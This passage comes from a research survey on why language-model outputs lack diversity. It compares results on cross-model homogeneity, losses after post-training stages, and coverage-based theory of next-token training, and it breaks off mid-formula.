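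*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) uses another baseline to compare 51,240 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study describes each story by 213 narrative features, such as who narrates and how the conflict ends, then compares two models' stories for the same prompt with their stories for different but similar prompts. The distance between the models' stories was 41% smaller when the prompt was the same. This reduction barely changed when Sedaghat Payam left out the features most closely related to each prompt. But people would also write more similar stories from the same prompt than from different ones, and the study has no human comparison to show by how much.

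Parikh checks whether one-word answers match exactly instead of comparing embeddings. Across the 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. Even when the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer often gave the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. For short answers, exact matches are stronger evidence than embedding scores that different companies' models answer alike, but they don't show that longer answers are equally similar.

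### Are people any more varied?

The river is among the oldest human images for time, so models that often use it might be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but discarded the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Parikh compared models' one-word answers with published norms that record what people name first in each category. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources share. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model answers but only 36% of people's. Just 31% of people named oak as their first tree. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. Countries were an exception because 66% of the people named their own, the United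 States, while models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada.

The comparison is approximate because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and they listed as many examples as they could rather than choosing one. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with amateur writers on Reddit. They chose 44 writing prompts and two human stories for each, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second writer was unlikely to have borrowed from the first. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt. The test is to decide which of two stories has a narrative more similar to that of a third, reference story.

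Human raters judged 100 of these comparisons. When the reference came from a model, they chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time. To cover all the stories, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each one into themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the embeddings of these parts. The results matched the human raters' choices 82% of the time. When one of the two candidates was by the same model as the reference, this method selected that candidate 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference was by a human, the method selected the other human story over a model's only 31% of the time.

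A person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. D K and Hatzel suggest this happens because models write a kind of average story. An average shares something with each human story, while two human stories may differ from it in opposite directions. The result covers only short amateur fiction, and human raters checked only 11 comparisons in which a human reference story was paired with one human and one model candidate.

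*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar gap in teaching materials. Those written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were 27% more alike, by embedding similarity, than those written by humans, even when the prompts asked for variety.

### Similar content in different forms

Embedding similarity can overstate how alike two answers seem to a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, separately for meaning and form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. Ratings of form depended mostly on layout, especially whether both answers used lists.

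The researchers then applied 25 metrics to 18 models, with at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts. For each metric, they measured the average distance between two answers from the same model, $D_{\text{intra}}$, from different models, $D_{\text{inter}}$, and from a random pair that usually answers different prompts, $D_{\text{random}}$. They combined the three into one score:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

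$N$ is 1 if answers from different models are no further apart than answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence distance | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Difference in length (characters) | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
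| Distance in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Difference in closing formula | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The differences in form are clear. Answers from two different models differed in length three times as much as two answers from the same model, and each model had its own ways of opening and closing a reply.

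The $N$ of 0.905 is weaker evidence of similar content than it appears, because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts. The baseline in *Artificial Hivemind* has the same problem. Sharing a prompt accounts for most of the drop from 0.895. Without the random pairs as a baseline, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

### Whether newer models are more varied

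Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, report that output diversity has improved over time. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 different wordings rather than repeating one prompt. A language model split the answers into factual claims, and a classifier grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The score is the effective number of different claims, adjusted for how completely each sample covers what the model might say.

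Diversity rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families but not in Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, with an effective 2,621 claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for each topic contained 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, when the correct figure is about 16%.

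Models also made more varied claims when they could use retrieved web pages. Larger models made less varied claims, as in *NoveltyBench*. But Wright and colleagues measured variety across differently worded prompts, and that variety can rise without any change in output diversity.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using one answer per model to each prompt. On a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, the average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the *Artificial Hivemind* queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

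| Survey | What it compares | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | One model's claims across 200 wordings | More varied, except in Qwen |
| Qiu and colleagues | One model's repeated answers | More alike on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from different models | Further apart on 14 of the 21 metrics that changed significantly |
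| Patel and colleagues | Answers from different companies' models | More alike in embeddings |
| Parikh | One model's one-word answers against all other models' | No clear overall trend |

Only the second row tracks output diversity directly, and it suggests a decline. The data come from 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. The models' sizes and designs also changed between releases, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

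It is less clear whether different companies' models are converging. Qiu and colleagues, like Patel and colleagues, found that the embedding distance between models fell, in their case by 10%. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and that measure matched human ratings of meaning more closely. Models may cover increasingly similar topics while differing more in the specific points they make.

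Parikh scores how unusual each model's answers are compared with those of all the other models. Each extra bit means the answers are half as common elsewhere. GPT models' answers became more conventional, with scores falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude scores fell to 1.00 with Opus 4.5. Some later Claude models scored higher, including Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, but Opus 5.5 stayed low at 1.35. Parikh found no clear overall trend after comparing small models with small ones and flagships with flagships.

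### What surveys cannot show about the cause

Researchers who survey deployed chatbots see only the finished product and usually don't know what text a company trained its model on. Some of the sameness may come from settings unrelated to training, such as hidden system prompts that consumer chatbots may add. Reasoning settings also matter. When Parikh turned reasoning off in 25 models that allow it, their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Of the 25, 22 gave more conventional answers with the default setting.

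The same pattern could arise because companies pretrain on much the same web text, tune their models towards similar preferences, or train on text written by other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination from model-written text as possible explanations, but don't determine the cause. Comparing large models with small ones, or new models with old ones, doesn't determine it either, because size, release date and the amount of post-training tend to change together.

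Parikh tested whether models simply favour the most common words in the training text. The models' favourite answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", for example, but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had picked words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. This counts against overall word frequency as the main cause, but not against pretraining in general, because "carrot" might still be the usual example in passages that name a single vegetable.

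Public information about a model's training can narrow the possible explanations. According to DeepSeek's documentation, v3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from the same base model. In Parikh's census, v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, so training after the original base model can make a large difference to output diversity. But v3.2 had both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and comparing the two finished models cannot separate the effects of these changes.

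## Comparisons of training text, base models and post-trained models

A few developers publish their training text, their base models and the checkpoints they save between training stages. Researchers can use these to compare the diversity of the training text with that of the model's output after each stage, and see where diversity falls.

### From training text to base model

Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the spread of its corpus, but real models may fall short. Wu and Farnia checked for this in three model families with public training text: OLMo from the Allen Institute, and Pythia and GPT-Neo from EleutherAI. They split short passages from each corpus into a prefix and a continuation, then had the model continue the same prefixes. The table gives the conditional entropy of 20,000 such pairs as an effective number of continuations. Unmodified sampling draws from the model's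 own probabilities, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Unmodified sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

All three models produced text that was less varied than their training text under every sampling method. With unmodified sampling, the shortfall was 12% for OLMo and 8% for each of the other two. Five repetitions of the measurement gave almost the same numbers, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

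These percentages may understate the loss of output diversity. Greedy decoding produces one continuation per prefix, so its output diversity is zero, yet it scores 219 for OLMo. This is because the measure treats similar prefixes as partly the same prompt and counts differences between their continuations as variety. With the greedy score as a rough floor, OLMo's unmodified sampling scores about two thirds of the way from that floor to the training text, and Pythia and GPT-Neo score about three quarters of the way.

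The short passages are a more serious limitation, since a continuation of two to four tokens can finish a phrase but not develop a plot or an argument. A model could lose some rare phrases and still produce stories with as many different settings as those in its corpus. A fragment from the middle of a document is also an unusual prompt, because the model almost always had more preceding text in training. Still, the result is consistent with the mismatches that Izzo found between models and exact corpus counts. Some modest loss of diversity from corpus to base model therefore seems likely, at least for short phrases.

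Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, take a more favourable view of base models. They start from the fact that human text has many authors, and that a short stretch of conversation rarely settles who is speaking. The distribution of what people say next is therefore a mixture:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz$$

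Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the next turn, and $z$ stands for the speaker, including that person's beliefs, mood and goals. A model that matches human text has to spread its predictions over everyone who might be speaking. This argument assumes plenty of representative text and training that reaches the best possible fit. To see how close real models come to this ideal, Kang and colleagues tested seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each.

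One test compares the probability a model gives to a person's actual next turn with the probability it gives to its own samples. Base models gave the two nearly equal probability, while post-trained models gave their own samples much higher probability than human text. The base-model result is good evidence against a large loss of variety. A model's cross-entropy on human text is never lower than the entropy of that text, so a model whose own entropy equals its cross-entropy must have at least as much entropy as the text. Because the two were only nearly equal, base models could still be slightly less varied than human text.

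Another test uses MAUVE, a metric that scores the overlap between two collections of text from 0 to 1. It sorts embedded texts into clusters and compares the shares of human and model text in each. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and post-trained models scored well below that. But MAUVE pools replies to many different contexts, so it measures something close to across-input diversity. A model that gave only one well-chosen reply to each context could also score highly.

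Kang and colleagues compared eight continuations of the same context from each model, and base models were clearly more varied than their post-trained versions. Each context has only one human reply, so human variation cannot be measured in the same way. The study therefore does not directly test whether base models "capture the diversity of human speakers" within a single prompt. That claim also concerns collections of dialogue rather than the models' training text.

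The two studies conflict less than they appear to. There could be some loss of variety within each prompt even with a pooled score of 0.96, and a small loss even with nearly equal probabilities. Neither study shows how the variety of a base model's whole answers compares with the variety its corpus would support.

The difference between base and post-trained models is much clearer. In one travel-planning task, Kang and colleagues had models play a customer with a private list of wishes. Human customers mentioned an average of 0.9 wishes per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. In one example, the human and the base model both answered "how are you doing today?" with a short pleasantry, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating.

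### Early evidence of a loss after post-training

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a web post by a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave an early description of this difference. It compares davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies were far more varied. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

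The author also tried to get the model to give a different answer. After small changes to the middle of a reply about bugs, the text usually returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the samples became nonsense before they departed from the usual answer. The author concluded that post-training had done more than lower the model's effective temperature.

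The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model of human preferences. The author had discussed this explanation with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. Several sources then reported that text-davinci-002 had never gone through RLHF, and the author added a correction to the post. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The follow-up found more mode collapse in this model than in RLHF models, which in some cases had higher entropy than base models. The original observations still stood, but they did not reliably show which kind of training was responsible.

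Later researchers knew more about how their models had been trained, but they attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF lowered both per-input and across-input diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In two 2025 studies cited by Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in story writing at DPO, while Dang and colleagues pointed to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks.

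In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base and post-trained models on tasks that reward unpredictability. They used the Llama 3.1 base model in two sizes, three successive stages of Tülu 3, which is built on it, and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the distribution of the post-trained models' answers was roughly ten or more times further from uniform than that of the base models. Llama 3.1 Instruct answered 7 most of the time.

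The number 7 was also the base models' most common choice, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training may have exaggerated a preference that came from pretraining. In the 2022 post, however, text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that both favored 42.

West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The seeker was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A hider that chose uniformly at random would win 86% of rounds. The table shows how often each model won.

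| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RL | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 43.5% | 31.0% |

The model loses when it picks its own favourite place, so the loss rate measures the average probability it gives that place. For the larger Tülu model, this rose from about 25% in the base model to 47% after SFT and 65% after DPO. RL added only two more points. Both SFT and DPO narrowed the model's choices, which may be one reason that studies of different tasks attributed the narrowing to different stages.

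The same study includes four small poetry contests. Human judges rated the 70-billion-parameter base model's best poem the most original in all four, but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. However, the originality ratings apply to single poems and don't measure diversity across a model's outputs, since a model could write the same highly original poem many times.

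Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, also found that a base model's output was more varied than a post-trained model's, in the more practical task of writing artificial training data. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base and Instruct models three examples and asked for hundreds more. The average similarity between two maths problems was 0.31 for the base model and 0.42 for the Instruct model, even though the base model ran at a lower temperature (0.7 against 1.0). When each model wrote 500 posts for online newsgroups, the base model covered 19 of the 20 groups and the Instruct model covered at most 14.

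On coding questions, however, the base model's outputs were more alike than the Instruct model's (0.47 against 0.39), because the base model copied phrases from the examples. The Instruct model also usually wrote more realistic individual items. A base model's variety is therefore not always useful, and it can rise or fall when the model responds poorly to the prompt.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

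Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more systematically. The checkpoints are the base model and 12 models trained from it along three paths. The Think path trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct path trains it to answer directly. Both use SFT, DPO and RL. The third path, RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

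The researchers tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times. The table shows how semantic diversity, measured as the mean embedding distance between answers, changed at each stage. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

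| Path | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The first figure for Instruct combines a large loss of diversity with a partial recovery, though it looks like a smaller loss in the table. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. Diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks.

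The same kind of training, with the same next-token loss, first lowered diversity by 62 points and then raised it by 24, so the form of the loss cannot explain both changes. The example answers, or the order in which the model learned from them, must matter. Think's examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider mix of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues think this breadth explains the recovery, but the two sets also differ in whether they show reasoning and in what they teach, and no run changed only the number of sources.

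The effect of DPO also depended on the earlier training. It lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, where little diversity remained. Averages over 15 tasks hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points before RL lowered it by 37. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only about 20% on one-sentence news summaries.

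RL-Zero's 93% shows that RL does not have to cause a large loss of variety. But a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety, and most of these models gained little in quality. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The result for one RL-Zero version is harder to dismiss. After longer training on code, its share of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, rose from under 20% to 66%, while the mean distance between its answers rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. That distance includes wrong programs, so it doesn't prove that the correct ones stayed varied.

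### More varied words, less varied content

On most open-ended tasks, lexical diversity rose while semantic diversity fell. For stories, the expectation-adjusted distinct score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all 15 tasks, the Vendi Score dropped from about 3.4 effective answers in 16 samples to about 1.8.

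Part of the lexical rise could come from less repetition within each story, because the score pools the words of all 16 answers. A base model that keeps repeating a paragraph gets a low score even if its stories have nothing in common. On GSM8K, however, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and it also fell on several other maths and code tasks. Karouzos and colleagues' summary that the loss is "semantic, not lexical" therefore fits stories and open questions better than it fits maths.

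On the questions about values in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics, both Think and Instruct kept 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. Think's contradiction score stayed above 1, at 1.04, meaning its answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. Think may have kept a wider range of positions, or it may have been less consistent.

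### Answers without the reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and this format might make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block so that the models had to answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss lies in the models' weights, not in the reasoning format.

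For most tasks, their numbers support this. On GSM8K, the final Think model's mean distance stayed at 0.05 while accuracy fell by 18 points. On HumanEval, diversity nearly halved. The three summary tasks are clear exceptions:

| Summary task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
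| One-sentence BBC summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On the first two tasks, removing the reasoning restored most of the lost distance but lowered quality. An AI judge preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. Even so, the format affects diversity on some tasks, and the statement about "any task" is too strong.

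The test also puts the models in a situation they were not trained for. It shows how a model that learned to reason behaves when it has to skip that step, but it doesn't show how the same model would behave if it had never learned to reason.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Some of the lost diversity doesn't matter to users, because wrong answers also add to diversity. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers.

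The share that remained was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and between 57% and 64% on the maths tasks. On the two programming tasks, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. These shares are uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for the final Think model imply about 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP. With either set of figures, errors account for part of the drop, but considerable narrowing remains among correct answers on most of these tasks.

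Embeddings may also miss differences between programs. A direct comparison of the structure of correct programs showed a larger change on MBPP, where the mean distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think (0 means identical structure). On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

The remaining variety is useful when a user can draw many answers and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so this comparison is better evidence about accuracy than about diversity.

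A fairer comparison is between models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on maths both solved about 49% on the first try. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that repeated attempts help more when they are less alike.

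Voting can also reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, every model's majority answer was less accurate than a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

The shared temperature of 0.6 slightly favours the post-trained models in all these comparisons. The base model's mean distance was 0.37 at its recommended setting instead of 0.32, so testing each model at its own recommended setting would probably show a larger loss of diversity. The difference is far too small to explain the 62% drop.

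### Larger models lose more

*NoveltyBench* found that larger chatbots often gave less varied output than smaller ones, but it tested only finished chatbots, so the trend could have come from pretraining or post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions at each size, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion.

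Each model wrote stories that began with "Once upon a time". An AI judge then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. After post-training, the larger models wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones, so the gap between base and post-trained models grew with size.

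Prompting for variety made post-trained models' stories more diverse, but all the models remained much less diverse than their base versions. In one method, the model brainstormed ideas and then wrote from them. In another, it wrote several stories in a row with an instruction to make them different. The second method raised diversity more. The Llama models' diversity also stayed roughly constant with this method as model size increased, instead of falling.

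Base models produce more incoherent text than post-trained models, and incoherent text can raise the entropy of the labels. But larger base models generally write more coherently than smaller ones, so incoherence probably doesn't explain why their output is more varied. The decline in variety with size among post-trained models is harder to interpret, because companies may not post-train every size in the same way.

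Springer and colleagues also trained three smaller models with a uniform recipe, as a baseline for an experiment with annotated pretraining text. The base models again became more varied with size, with entropy rising from 8.24 at 0.6 billion parameters to 8.47 at 1 billion and 8.56 at 2.5 billion. After ordinary SFT, the entropies were 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88, which show no steady decline. These models span a much narrower range of sizes than the released ones, so a slow decline would be easy to miss.

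The results of West and Potts suggest that the trend also depends on the task. When models picked a single random number, the 70-billion-parameter versions, including the base model, were less uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones. In hide-and-seek, the larger base model was less predictable, as the story results would suggest, but so were all three larger Tülu models. Only Llama 3.1 Instruct became more predictable with size. A larger model may have learned more plausible settings and characters for stories, but it doesn't need that knowledge to choose among eleven numbers or seven hiding places.

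### One base model, many descendants

All of these comparisons between base and post-trained models hold pretraining fixed, which helps locate where diversity is lost. For example, Olmo 3's Think and RL-Zero models share a corpus, an architecture and a starting point, so their different levels of diversity must come from later training. For the same reason, these comparisons cannot show whether a different corpus or pretraining objective would have left more variety in the finished assistant.

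Comparing Olmo 3 with Llama or Qwen would not answer that question, because these families differ in both pretraining and post-training. A model labeled "base" may also have already gone through mid-training. Karouzos and colleagues started with Olmo 3 after that stage, so their figures don't show any variety lost earlier. A direct test has to change one part of pretraining, apply the same post-training to each resulting model, and compare the answers.

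## Theory: what next-token prediction does to the range of outputs

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, minimizing cross-entropy would make a base model's unmodified samples as varied as its training text. Real base models seem to fall somewhat short of this, which must be because real training and sampling differ from the ideal case. Corpora are finite, networks cannot represent or learn every distinction, optimizers stop before they reach the best fit, and sampling settings often cut off unlikely tokens. Sampling settings cannot explain the whole shortfall, because Wu and Farnia also found one with unmodified sampling.

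### How close a model can get

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied what a model can learn to generate from a finite but growing training set. They define a language as an infinite set of valid strings. The model is trained on random strings from one language, and the only other information available is a list of candidate languages that includes it. As the data grows, the chance that the model can produce an invalid string should go to zero, and the chance that it can produce every valid string missing from the training data should go to one. They call failing the first requirement hallucination and failing the second mode collapse. They proved that, for most lists of candidates, no next-token predictor can meet both requirements.

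This doesn't contradict the ideal case. A model that only repeated its training strings at their observed frequencies would get closer to the true distribution as its training set grew, but with any finite training set it would lack every string it hadn't seen. The definitions are also very strict. A model that misses even one valid string counts as mode-collapsed, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an invalid string counts as hallucination. Ordinary language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so by these definitions they have full range and always hallucinate. Top-p sampling removes many invalid strings, along with some valid ones.

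Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that a learner can achieve both goals for any countable list if it sees examples of invalid strings as well. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) treats both error and range as matters of degree and leaves open when a higher error rate allows a wider range.

For anyone sampling a model, an answer's chance of appearing in ten or a thousand tries matters more than whether it is possible at all.

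### The coverage profile

*The Coverage Principle* builds a theory of pretraining on that idea. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the data, and $q(y\mid x)$ for the model's probability. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompt-answer pairs, drawn from the data, for which the model gives the answer at most $1/N$ of the probability it has in the data distribution for that prompt. Lower values mean better coverage.

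Suppose 70% of the stories in the data are set in a lighthouse, 20% in a village and 10% in a station, while the model's probabilities for these settings are 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. The model's probability is too low by a factor of about 2 for villages and 100 for stations. So $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is 0.3, $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.1, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is zero for any $N$ above 100.

The factor by which the model underrates a kind of output is roughly the number of model draws needed to match one draw from the data. One draw from the data has a 10% chance of being a station story, while a hundred draws from the model have a 9.5% chance of including one. Best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, can therefore make up for underrating by a factor of up to roughly $N$, but not much more.

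*The Coverage Principle* proves this in both directions. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is at most one half, about 920 draws are enough for best-of-N to score within $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}+0.01$ of a single draw from the data, on any task with scores between 0 and 1. Conversely, every model has some task on which the best of $N$ draws falls short of a single draw from the data by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This task is artificial, since it rewards exactly the answers that the model underrates by a factor of $2N$ or more. Poor coverage therefore guarantees failure on some task, but not necessarily one that matters in practice.

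KL divergence is the mean of $\log(p/q)$ over answers from the data, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the tail probability that $\log(p/q)$ is at least $\log N$. Two simple models show how these measures can give conflicting results.

| Model | KL (nats) | $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every real answer half its true probability and spends the other half on nonsense | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gives a tenth of the answers a thousandth of their true probability and spreads the surplus over the rest | 0.60 | 0.10 |

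The second model has lower KL, and therefore lower cross-entropy, and is better for someone who takes a single sample. The first is better for someone who takes a hundred samples and can discard nonsense, because it has lost none of the valid outputs. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also connects cross-entropy to the single-sample case. It derives a training loss for success within $N$ samples, which reduces to ordinary cross-entropy at $N=1$.

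### From low loss to good coverage

A low KL divergence still limits how bad coverage can be. For $N$ of at least $e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)}$$

If the KL divergence is 2 nats, the model underestimates the probability of at most 34% of the data by a factor of 1,000 or more, and of at most 16% by a factor of a million or more. The limit drops to 10% at a factor of about 1.3 billion.

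The bound becomes useless for long answers because the KL of an answer is the sum of its per-token contributions. A KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. At 20 nats, the bound for a factor of a million is 1.56, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For the bound to fall to 10%, the factor $N$ would have to be around $10^{87}$.

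A more careful derivation cannot substantially strengthen this bound, because *The Coverage Principle* gives pairs of distributions that come close to it. The paper also gives a one-parameter family of models in which the KL can grow in proportion to sequence length, whichever model the training method picks. A stronger result therefore has to use more specific facts about how next-token training chooses a model.

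A biased coin shows that coverage can be good even when KL is infinite. Suppose the coin lands heads 1% of the time and a model estimates this rate from 100 flips. There is a 37% chance that all the flips are tails. If they are, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero, and its KL divergence from the true coin is infinite. But the true coin lands heads only 1% of the time, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.01, however large $N$ is. With 1,000 flips, there is about a 97% chance that the estimate is at least half the true rate, in which case the model doesn't underestimate the probability of either outcome by more than a factor of 2.

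The model in the first case scores well even though it will never produce heads, because the profile weights each lost answer by how common it is in the data. Losses of many rare answers still add up, however. With 100 equally common kinds of story and only 100 training stories, a model that copied the observed frequencies would miss 37 kinds on average, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ would be about 0.37 for every large $N$. Finite data alone can therefore narrow a model's range of outputs, although real networks can also generalize to kinds of text they have rarely or never seen.

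### The main theorem

The central result of *The Coverage Principle* extends the coin example to general families of models. It concerns the model that gives the $n$ training answers the highest probability, which is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the training set. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and for $N\ge 8$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log R(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log R(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

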